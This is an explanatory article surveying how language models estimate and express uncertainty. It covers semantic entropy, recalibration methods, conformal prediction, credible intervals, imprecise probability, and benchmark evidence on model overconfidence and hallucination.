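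Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions and found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning. They used ten answers per question, so the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single reply, plus the computation for comparing the answers. A small sample also gives only a rough figure. If the model's true rate of answering 1987 is 70%, another batch of 20 answers could easily contain 12 or 16 that say 1987.

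If a model has learned a common misconception, all 20 answers may repeat it, and their agreement won't reveal the error. Conversely, a model asked to name a prime below 208 could give 20 different answers, all of them right. The program can also group answers incorrectly. In one case Farquhar and colleagues describe, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and treated the model as unsure.

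Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for when agreement is calibrated in base models, which have learned only to predict the next token in large amounts of text. If a base model gave its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right 60% of the time, it could improve its predictions by giving that answer slightly less probability. Training should produce such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer.

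In experiments, base models that replied in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Models were no longer well calibrated after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies, or when they reasoned in writing before answering. The second result fits the theory, because a model may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Current chatbots usually have that further training and often reason before answering, so 70% agreement among a chatbot's answers shouldn't be read as a 70% chance of being right.

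### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A small classifier can learn to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues trained one on the model's final activations, using 400 training questions from each dataset. Such a classifier adds almost no computation when the model runs, but it requires access to the model's internals and, for training, a set of answers marked right or wrong.

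The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.69, and it performed worse when its training questions came from a different set than its test questions. A classifier trained on trivia may learn signs of difficulty that are specific to trivia. Kadavath and colleagues had a similar concern about P(IK), which they suspected might partly be learning how hard questions are in general.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Access needed | Typical failure |
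|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities | Splits one claim among many phrasings |
| P(True) | One short query | Token probabilities, or repeated replies | Model favours its own answers |
| P(IK) | One reading of the question | Internals and marked answers | Poor calibration on new tasks |
| Verbalized confidence | A few tokens | Text only | Changes with the wording of the request |
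| Agreement | Usually 10 or more answers, plus comparisons | Text only | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Classifier on activations | Almost none | Internals and marked answers | Learns patterns that don't transfer |

### Choosing between the methods

Many methods need access to a model's token probabilities or other internal data. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for medical consultations, and 16 of them need such access. The other 11 need only the model's text, so they also work with closed commercial models.

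The ranking of the methods is less stable than the figures from Farquhar and colleagues suggest. Kim and Kang compared token probabilities with verbalized confidence in 20 combinations of model and question set. In eight of them, the method with the lower calibration error changed when the researchers measured token probabilities on the original prompt instead of the bare question. On average, token probabilities were worse than verbalized confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones when measured on the bare question, but better when measured on the original prompt. Kim and Kang tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial models.

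Comparisons between models have a different flaw, which is that a model can look better calibrated just because it is more accurate. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models that state 100% confidence in every answer. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.40, although neither model's stated confidence helps the reader spot mistakes. To correct for this, Yang and colleagues compared models on questions that both got right or both got wrong, among other checks. The model that had looked better calibrated often no longer did, whether they used verbalized confidence, P(True) or agreement. The models they tested included OpenAI's open GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3.

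With a closed model, the practical options are usually to ask it to state a probability or to ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answers agree. Asking once is reasonable for everyday questions, while 20 answers may be worth the expense when a mistake would be serious. With either method, the developer should test the exact prompt on questions with known answers.

### Correcting the raw number

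A developer can also use those known answers to recalibrate the model, adjusting its raw confidence to match its past accuracy. Suppose the developer of the museum model has a record of 200 similar questions on which 13 or 14 of the 20 answers agreed, and the most common answer was right on 104 of them, or 52%. The raw confidence of 0.70 would then become 0.52, and the model would report "1987, about 52% likely".

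A label marks one of the model's own answers as right or wrong. The record has to come from the same model and the same method, since 0.70 from agreement and 0.70 from a stated number may correspond to very different success rates. It also has to be fairly large, because the standard error of the 52% is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 labelled answers but about 11 points with 20.

Isotonic regression extends this correction to every level of confidence. It finds the series of steps that best fits the labelled answers without letting the corrected probability fall as the raw confidence rises. Suppose 54 of 100 answers were right when 13 samples agreed, but only 50 of 100 when 14 agreed. The drop is probably chance, so the method merges the two groups and assigns 52% to both. It can fit almost any rising pattern, but with few labels it may also fit noise.

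Temperature scaling is simpler and has only one adjustable number, the temperature T. It divides the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities by T before converting them. For a single yes-or-no probability p, the corrected probability q satisfies

ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p))/T

The developer picks the T that best fits the labelled answers. Values above 1 make the model less confident. With T = 2.5, for example, 99% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 71%. Kadavath and colleagues found that T = 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of a chat-trained model on three different multiple-choice tests.

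Temperature scaling can't correct every pattern of errors because it adjusts all probabilities with a single number. Reducing 70% to 52% in the museum case would take a temperature of about 10.6, which would also reduce 95% to 57%, even if answers at that level were nearly always right. Temperature scaling also never moves a yes-or-no probability from above 50% to below it, and it leaves 100% unchanged. It is therefore poorly suited to probabilities based on agreement between samples, since all 20 samples may share the same error. Platt scaling, a related method, adds a second number that can shift all the probabilities up or down.

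Simple corrections often work well because they need few labels. Guo and colleagues tested several on image and document classifiers. For one image classifier, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Neither method improves discrimination, because when applied to a single confidence score, temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order and isotonic regression can only keep the order or create ties.

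Both methods assume that new questions resemble the labelled ones. Suppose someone uses the museum model to answer questions about household repairs, where it has learned some popular myths. When 14 of 20 answers to a repair question agree, that answer may be right only 30% of the time, but the model will still report 52% because the correction doesn't account for the change of subject. Labelling a few dozen answers about household repairs would reveal the problem, but labelling more about museums wouldn't help.

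Even labels from the right subject may not be enough if there are too few of them. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, used isotonic regression to correct P(True) scores from Google's Gemini 1.0 models. With 2,000 labelled trivia questions, calibration became nearly perfect. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they had only 100 labelled questions, and the scores remained too poorly calibrated for them to use.

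### Probabilities in long answers

A biography or a medical summary contains many claims, and a reader can't tell from one number for the whole text which of them to check. Comparing several versions written by the model doesn't work well either, because one version may describe the person's family where another describes their career. Such differences may reflect uncertainty only about the order in which to present the facts.

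Farquhar and colleagues solved this by splitting the text into separate claims. They then generate questions that each claim could answer and have the original model answer each question three more times. They group these answers with the original claim by meaning, calculate the semantic entropy, and average it over the questions for that claim. A text with seven claims and two questions per claim needs 42 extra answers, in addition to splitting the text and comparing the answers.

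The researchers tested the method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. It separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). When they discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims, however, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

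Claims in the same answer often fail together because they share a premise. If a model confuses two chemists with the same name, it may get the birthplace, university and prizes all wrong. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the claims are either all true or all false, that chance is 90%, and there is a 10% chance that every claim is false. The individual probabilities and the expected number of true claims, nine, are the same in both cases, so a reader can't use them to tell which case applies.

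Splitting the text may also hide the shared error. A program could turn one claim into the question "Which prize did she win after leaving Uppsala?" If she never studied at Uppsala, the model may still give the same prize every time, because the question contains the false premise. A better reply would state the premise separately: "I'm about 80% sure this is the right chemist. If so, the dates are about 95% likely to be correct." Assuming the dates would be wrong for anyone else, the overall probability that they are correct is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%.

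### Words instead of numbers

A model can also express its confidence with words such as "probably" or "highly unlikely". Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, using five levels from "lowest" to "highest", each covering a range of 20 percentage points. To score the replies, they converted each word to the middle of its range, so "medium" counted as 50%. GPT-3's calibration was similar with words and numbers. Arbitrary names for the levels worked slightly better than meaningful words, so the model had apparently learned what the levels meant from the training examples rather than from the ordinary meaning of the words.

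Readers have no list showing which probability each phrase stands for, so Chaudhry and colleagues took their phrases from a survey in which people had matched uncertainty phrases to ranges of probability. They computed P(True) for each of a model's answers, corrected it with isotonic regression, added the matching phrase to the answer, and trained the model on these answers. The trained models produced well-calibrated phrases for short factual answers. Calibration was best when the phrase came after the answer, perhaps because the model could then base the phrase on the answer it had just written.

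Chaudhry and colleagues argue that words are more intuitive than numbers and fit more naturally into a sentence. Words are also less precise, since 41% and 59% both become "medium" on the five-level scale. A model can keep the precision by putting the number beside the word, as in "possibly 1987 (about 52%)".

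## How can a model give a range, and what does the range mean?

People use "confidence interval" for two kinds of range that a model can give. One is a range for a quantity, as in "The museum opened between 1984 and 1990, with 90% confidence." The other is a range around a probability, as in "The pump has a 60% chance of fitting, between 40% and 80%."

When a model gives a 90% range for a museum's opening date, the range expresses a belief that the date has a 90% chance of lying inside it. Statisticians call this a credible interval. A confidence interval, by contrast, requires a random sample, which a model recalling a date doesn't have. A statistician calculates it by a method that would contain the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, acknowledge that they test credible intervals but call them confidence intervals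 because the term is more familiar. The name hardly matters when the range is for a quantity such as a date, because a tester can look up the date and see whether the range contains it. A range around a probability is harder to check. A pump will either fit or not, and no measurement will show that its chance of fitting was really 55%.

### How often the ranges contain the truth

Frontier models' ranges miss the true value far more often than they should. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models invented data sets and asked them to estimate how strongly one variable affects another, with a 95% range for each estimate. Only 46% of the ranges from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contained the true effect, as did 39% of the ranges from all twelve models together.

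The models calculated these ranges from data, so the ranges come close to textbook intervals. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was near the truth but the range was too narrow, and would typically have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the truth. Coverage fell from 79% on clean data to 29% on the data with the noisiest measurements. One task suggests that the calculations can assume one way of adjusting the data and leave out the chance that another was right. The true effect was 0.42, and different adjustments gave results from 0.11 to 0.82. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reported 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 on three attempts.

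Models do better at forecasting. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for 90% ranges on 1,000 quantities in the news, such as the silver supply deficit in 2025, and let them search older articles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the target, with ranges that contained the correct answer 79% of the time, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 76% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 75%. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The models widened their ranges on questions where their estimates were worse, though not by enough. Naming a confidence level in the prompt also helped. Without one, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68%.

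Memory alone is a weaker basis for a range. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the correct answers from raw data so that models couldn't recall a published figure. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, only 9% to 44% of the models' 95% ranges contained the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10%.

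More reasoning does not reliably improve coverage. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, it widened the ranges without significantly improving coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko found that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

Wide ranges can also miss the answer. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested predictions of how well algorithms would perform. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the algorithms' true confidence intervals, yet GPT-5's contained the answer only 15% of the time and Gemini 3's only 13%, compared with 37% for random ranges. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), which covers forecasts of experimental results, the ranges for one accuracy measure roughly doubled in width, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but the share containing the true result rose only from 59% to 61%. Widening ranges doesn't help if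 they are centered too far from the answer, or if the extra width goes to questions whose ranges already contained it.

### The Winkler score

Coverage is also easy to game, since a model could reach exactly 90% with infinitely wide ranges on nine questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow one on the tenth. The Winkler score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, penalizes both width and misses. For a range from l to u at confidence level 1 − α, it is

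score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the truth)

The distance is zero if the range contains the truth, and a lower score is better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the multiplier is 20. If the truth is 7, a range of 3 to 5 has a width of 2 and misses by 2, so it scores 2 + 20 × 2 = 42. A range of 1 to 9 contains the truth, so it scores only its width, 8. If the truth were 4, both ranges would contain it, and the narrow one would score better, with 2 instead of 8.

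The multiplier, which is 20 for a 90% range, makes the score proper. Raising the upper end by a small amount always adds that amount to the score, but it also subtracts 20 times that amount if the truth lies above the range. The change therefore improves the expected score if the truth has more than a 5% chance of being above the upper end. The same reasoning applies at the lower end, so a forecaster expects the best score from a range when it assigns a 5% chance to the truth being above it and a 5% chance to the truth being below it. At 99% the multiplier is 200, so scores at different levels aren't comparable.

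When a set of questions mixes populations with percentages, a miss by a million people would outweigh every other error. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the ranges and the answers before scoring, so a range of 100 to 200 counts as equal in width to one of 1 million to 2 million. The score stays proper, but it works only for positive quantities. On this measure GPT-5.1 clearly beat GPT-5.4, although the two had almost the same coverage.

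### FermiEval and the missing tails

Epstein and colleagues built a test called FermiEval from rough-estimate questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. They put 500 test questions to small, inexpensive models of the time, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, ranges meant to contain the true answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. The requested confidence level made little difference to how often ranges contained the answer. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

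Epstein and colleagues suggest that coverage plateaus because each reply draws on only part of the model's full distribution of plausible answers, as if that part were the whole. If the part contains 65% of the distribution, a 90% range covers 90% of that, or 58.5%, and a 99% range covers about 64%. Coverage could not exceed 65% at any requested level.

The theory implies that if the slice moves at random from one reply to the next, a developer could remedy the problem by asking for a 90% range 100 times, then taking roughly the fifth-lowest lower end and the fifth-highest upper end. With enough replies, these two values approach the ends of the full 90% range, whatever the size of the slice. But Epstein and colleagues offer the theory as an assumption. The remedy can also only recover the model's full distribution, so if that distribution centres on a false figure, the combined range will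 too.

A developer with access to token probabilities can compute a range from them instead of asking the model for one. Epstein and colleagues took the probability that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each power of ten and added up the most likely ones until their total reached the requested confidence level. Coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% level and from 64% to 90% at the 99% level. At the 90% level, however, the Winkler score got worse because the added width outweighed the gain in coverage.

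### Widening ranges with known answers

Conformal prediction corrects a model's ranges by using questions whose answers the developer already knows. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the version that Epstein and colleagues used.

1. The developer asks the model for 90% ranges for the opening years of 19 museums with known dates.
2. Each range gets a score, the number of years by which the true date falls outside it. If the date is inside, the score is negative and equals minus the distance to the nearer end. Suppose 11 scores are negative or zero and the rest are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 15.
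3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the one in position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, rounding up if necessary. Here it is 7.
4. Both ends of every new range move outwards by 7 years, so 1984 to 1990 becomes 1977 to 1997.

If the next museum resembles the first 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a combined ranking. So there is at least an 18 in 20 chance that its score is 7 or lower, in which case the widened range contains the date. This argument doesn't depend on how the model produced its ranges. If the ranges had been too wide, the score in step 3 would have been negative and the method would have narrowed them. In FermiEval, the method brought coverage close to the requested level for all three main models and reduced the average Winkler score at 99% by about 59%.

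A fixed correction of seven years is probably too large for a museum the model knows well and too small for a Roman temple. Hobor and colleagues instead divide each error by the width of the model's own range and use these ratios to choose a multiple. The corrected range extends that multiple of the original width on either side of the best guess. If the multiple is 1.5, a range of 1985 to 1989 around a best guess of 1987 becomes 1981 to 1993, and a 40-year range becomes 120 years wide. This brought coverage near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning setting and data set. But each correction relied on at most 30 known answers. With so few, the 95% correction equals the largest ratio, so one error that is unusually large for its range can inflate every range. A 99% correction needs at least 99 known answers.

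### Sets of answers

The same method works for multiple-choice questions, where the result is a set of options. Kumar, Lu and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023). The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right option. Suppose the score in position 18 of 19 is 0.82. The set for a new question then includes every option with a probability of at least 18%. If the model gives 55%, 25%, 12% and 8% to options A to D, the set is A and B. If it gives A 90%, the set is A alone.

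A larger set means the model is less sure, and Kumar and colleagues found that the model's top answer was right more often when the set was small. A model can also use a similar threshold to decide when to abstain. The 90% is an average over questions, not the chance that each set contains the right answer. A set of all four options is certain to contain it, so if some sets are that large and the average is 90%, other sets must have a chance below 90%.

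Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, can be nearly right overall but too low for some cases. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) found this problem where effects varied most from person to person. Calibrating on similar cases raised coverage in the worst-covered part of the data from 87% to 98%, but 4.7% of the ranges became infinite because there were too few similar cases to calibrate on.

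The guarantee also requires new questions to be similar enough to the known ones that shuffling them together would make no difference. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high-school computer science questions and tested on business ethics questions, coverage was about 83% instead of the intended 90%.

The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and the quantization, which is the numerical precision at which a computer stores the model. They tested eight small models with a 90% target. In one comparison, coverage averaged 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration and 63.9% when they didn't, and the worst mismatch gave 50.8%. Other mismatches did little harm or made the sets too large.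 An operator who lowers the precision to save memory may therefore lose the guarantee without noticing. To prevent this, a developer can calibrate under every likely setting and use the most cautious threshold, but this makes the sets larger.

### What "between 40% and 80%" could mean

Suppose the model tells the dishwasher owner that the pump has a 60% chance of fitting, "between 40% and 80%". This range can't contain the outcome, because the pump will either fit (100%) or not fit (0%). If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen pumps had fitted, a textbook confidence interval would put the share of the whole stock that fits at about 50% to 70%. But the owner is asking about one pump, and the model has probably not sampled any.

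The range might show how much the model's answer varies when someone rewords the question. Ten versions of the prompt could produce probabilities from 40% to 80%. That range measures only how stable the method is. The average of the ten numbers would probably be more useful to the person asking.

A range might instead describe how far the model expects new evidence to move its probability. The parts diagram would settle the question, while a forum post by another owner might only move the probability to 50% or 70%. The possible later values, weighted by how likely each is, must average 60%, because a model that expects its probability to rise should already have raised it.

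A range can show disagreement among experts. For example, five repairers might give estimates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. How closely they agree is informative only if they judged independently. Repairers who all read the same forum could agree closely because they relied on the same poor evidence.

The range might also be a set of admissible probabilities, meaning that the evidence rules out anything below 40% or above 80% but doesn't favour any value in between. The owner can't tell from the numbers alone which meaning is intended, so a model that gives such a range needs to briefly explain what it means.

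### One probability, two widths

A second-order probability is a probability distribution over another probability. It is easiest to understand when the uncertainty is about a real frequency, such as the share of pumps in a large stock that fit. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a share with a Beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). Each pump checked adds 1 to a if it fits and 1 to b if it doesn't.

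Under Beta(1,1), every share from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Someone who starts with Beta(1,1) and then sees 49 pumps fit and 49 fail gets Beta(50,50).

| | Beta(50,50) | Beta(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next pump fits | 50% | 50% |
| 90% range for the share that fit | 42–58% | 5–95% |
| Chance after one more pump fits | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Chance after ten more in a row fit | 54.5% | 91.7% |

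Expected utility theory ranks options by their average value, so the width of the range makes no difference for a single purchase. The chance of failure is 50% in both columns, so trying the £10 pump first costs the owner £50 on average in either case.

The width of the range matters when one result changes the estimate for the next. Suppose a repair shop gains £10 on each pump that fits and loses £10 on each that doesn't. If the chance of fitting is 50%, the shop breaks even on average, so it has no reason to buy 20 pumps. But it could try one and buy 20 more only if that one fits. Under Beta(1,1), a success raises the chance to two thirds, and the 20 pumps then bring an average profit of £67. The trial succeeds half the time, so the plan is worth about £33. Under Beta(50,50), it is worth about £1. The width also matters if the shop must order 100 pumps at once. The number that fit has a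 standard deviation of 7 under Beta(50,50) and 29 under Beta(1,1), so a very bad batch is much more likely under Beta(1,1).

The width of a range alone is an unreliable guide to whether to investigate. If the shop knows that exactly half its stock fits, the range has no width, but the parts diagram would still show whether a particular pump fits. A range can also be wide when nobody has a way to narrow it. A useful range predicts how far an available check would move the probability, which matters only if the move could change the decision. The owner's threshold is 12.5% for the £10 pump and 50% for the £40 pump. A check that could move the probability only within 40% to 80% can't change her decision about the £10 pump, because that whole range is above 12.5%, but it might be worth doing for the £40 pump.

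### The case for sets of probabilities

Supporters of imprecise probability argue that weak evidence often doesn't justify any single number, even as an average. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) cites the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley for the idea of keeping a set of plausible distributions. One of Walley's models starts with a range of 0% to 100% and narrows it as observations arrive. With its usual setting, 6 successes in 10 trials give a range of 50% to 67%, and 60 in 100 give 59% to 61%. The range therefore distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence, whereas 50% alone could express either.

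Another weakness of starting from an even split is that the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. A person who knows nothing about a car might give "red" a 50% chance if the options are "red" and "not red", but 33% if they are "red", "blue" and "any other colour".

In Daniel Ellsberg's classic 1961 thought experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they give black a probability below one third. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they give black a probability above one third. No single probability for black fits both choices. Defenders of imprecise probability consider this a reasonable preference for known odds, while defenders of expected utility consider it a mistake.

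*Credal Large Language Models* uses a rule called interval dominance to decide whether a language model should answer. Under this rule, an answer with a probability of 55% to 70% dominates one with 20% to 40%, because its lowest value is above the other's highest. If the ranges overlap, neither answer dominates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model's reliability with Beta distributions whose parameters are ranges, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one starting belief.

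Critics object that sets of probabilities lead to bad decisions. An example the philosopher Adam Elga gave in 2010 can be adapted to the pump. Bet A wins £15 if the pump doesn't fit and loses £10 if it does. Bet B wins £15 if it fits and loses £10 if it doesn't. Together they guarantee £5. If the chance of fitting is p, the average gain is 15 − 25p on A and 25p − 10 on B, so A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. Anyone with a single probability will want at least one bet. Someone whose range is 30% to 70%, and who accepts only bets that look good at every value in it, will turn down both and miss a sure profit. Defenders reply that a person who knows both offers are coming should evaluate them as a pair, which gains £5 at every value of p. The example still counts against applying such a cautious rule to each bet separately.

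Another objection is that a range replaces one arbitrary number with two. If the evidence can't justify 60%, it is hard to see how it could justify a range of 40% to 80% over one of 38% to 83%. Including every possible starting belief, however stubborn, doesn't help, because the range then stays at 0% to 100% after any finite number of observations. Walley's model avoids this by limiting how stubborn a starting belief can be, but the analyst has to choose that limit.

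### Scoring a range around a probability

The Winkler score can't be applied directly to a single event. The result can only be 0% or 100%, so the best 90% range for it is always 0% to 100% unless one outcome has a chance below 5%. The Brier score takes a single number, so it treats a narrow distribution such as Beta(50,50) and a wide one such as Beta(1,1) as the same 50% forecast. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no score that returns a single number can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. A tester therefore has to decide what the range means before scoring it.

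If the range describes the share of a stock of pumps that fits, the tester can try many pumps to measure the share, then treat it like any other quantity. Another test needs only two pumps from each stock and asks for the chance that both fit. Beta(50,50) gives 25% and Beta(1,1) gives 33%. Over many stocks, a forecaster whose ranges have the right width gets a better Brier score on that question.

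If the range predicts how far new evidence will move the model's probability, a tester can record the range, let the model search for evidence, and check whether the new probability falls inside it. A model could pass this test by never changing its answer, so the tester should also compare the new probability with the outcome. If the range is based on rewordings of the question or on expert opinions, the tester can check whether it contains the model's answer to a new rewording or another expert's estimate.

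Sets of admissible probabilities are the hardest to score. Of 100 unrelated claims marked "40% to 80%", between about 40 and 80 should turn out to be true. But a model that always answered "0% to 100%" would pass this test. The tester therefore has to penalize wide ranges, and the size of the penalty determines which ranges score best.

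## How overconfident are current models, and why?

Models that give ranges too narrow to contain the truth also tend to overstate the chance that a single answer is right. Much of the evidence on recent models comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Each model answers every question and states how confident it is.

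The test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports a variant of expected calibration error (ECE) that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. On 24 November 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The next two models were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most this error, so average confidence was at most 67% for the model with the 20-point error but could have been as high as 97% for the other.

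An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale AI's figures for named models as of 18 February 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (with reasoning) | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

Underconfidence could account for some of the error, but not much, because Llama 4 Maverick gave few right answers that it could have underrated. Scale Labs describes frontier models in general as systematically overconfident on this test.

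Calibration has improved along with accuracy. The top model on the August 2025 edition of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points. But Yang and colleagues showed that a model can look better calibrated just because it is more accurate, so the two models with 46% accuracy are a fairer comparison.

The way the organizers chose the questions also makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary ones. They accepted a short-answer question only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 80% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 200 wrong. On a test of only those 200 questions, it would be 80% confident in each answer and get them all wrong. Newer models weren't used to select the questions, so the effect should be weaker for them, but it probably hasn't disappeared,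 since models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes.

Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because a model that is rightly confident gets marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Those two subjects make up about 18% of the test, so the estimate implies errors in roughly 5% of the whole key, too few to account for a gap of 39 points.

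### False claims in longer replies

Most people don't ask a chatbot for a confidence figure, and they assume it is sure of what it says. *HalluHard* (February 2026) measures how often such claims are false across 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source cited for it doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search and 53.8% without.

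Search helped mainly by stopping the models from inventing sources. On the research questions, it cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references that failed from 38.6% to 7%. But even with search, the cited source did not support the claim 29.5% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A reader who clicks the link and finds a real paper may well trust the claim more than it deserves.

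Each conversation had three turns, and hallucination rates rose in the later turns, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. A model can build on its earlier mistakes because it reads them as part of the conversation.

The researchers also asked models 350 short questions, some about invented things and others about obscure real ones, such as rarely cited papers or artworks in local galleries. Models abstained more often on the invented things and hallucinated more often on the obscure ones. The researchers explain that a model has seen a little text about an obscure painting, enough to prompt an answer but not enough to get it right.

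*HalluHard* measures error rather than calibration, since the models give no probabilities. Its questions are deliberately hard, and newer models have come out since February. *HalluWorld* (May 2026) checks models' claims against a fully specified reference world, which leaves less room for dispute about what is true. On its hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 17.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 17.8%, and OpenAI's older o3 15.5%, so newer models aren't better on every test.

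### Trusting an answer because it is one's own

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic noticed in 2022 that models tend to find their own answers plausible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) measured this by changing who appeared to have given the answer. The researchers used six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and multiple-choice questions with four options, only one of them correct. They asked the model how likely each option was to be correct, both when the option appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply and when the user supplied it.

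The four probabilities should add up to 100%. On average, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and between 135% and 243% when the user supplied them. The total depended on whether the researchers measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high".

The gap also appeared on questions without listed options, where average confidence was 7.5 to 19.6 points higher for answers framed as the model's own. This addresses a possible objection to the multiple-choice results, that some of the answers attributed to the model were options it would never have chosen. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, was 7.6 to 22.2 points more confident in its own answers. When asking for a percentage, the researchers wrote "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other,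 so the word "your" may account for part of the difference.

Models tend to be more confident in an answer they gave themselves than in one from the user, even though chatbots often defer to their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely that answer is to be right, although a total of 135% is still too high.

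### Why next-word training leads to false claims

Kalai and colleagues trace false claims back to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They argue that pretraining would produce errors even if all the text were true.

Their proof compares writing with a sorting task. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are true ones from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off, and false otherwise. Writing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting them correctly, and the theorem makes this precise:

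err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, and err_sort is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and the cut-off is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the cut-off appear in the training text and in the model's own writing.

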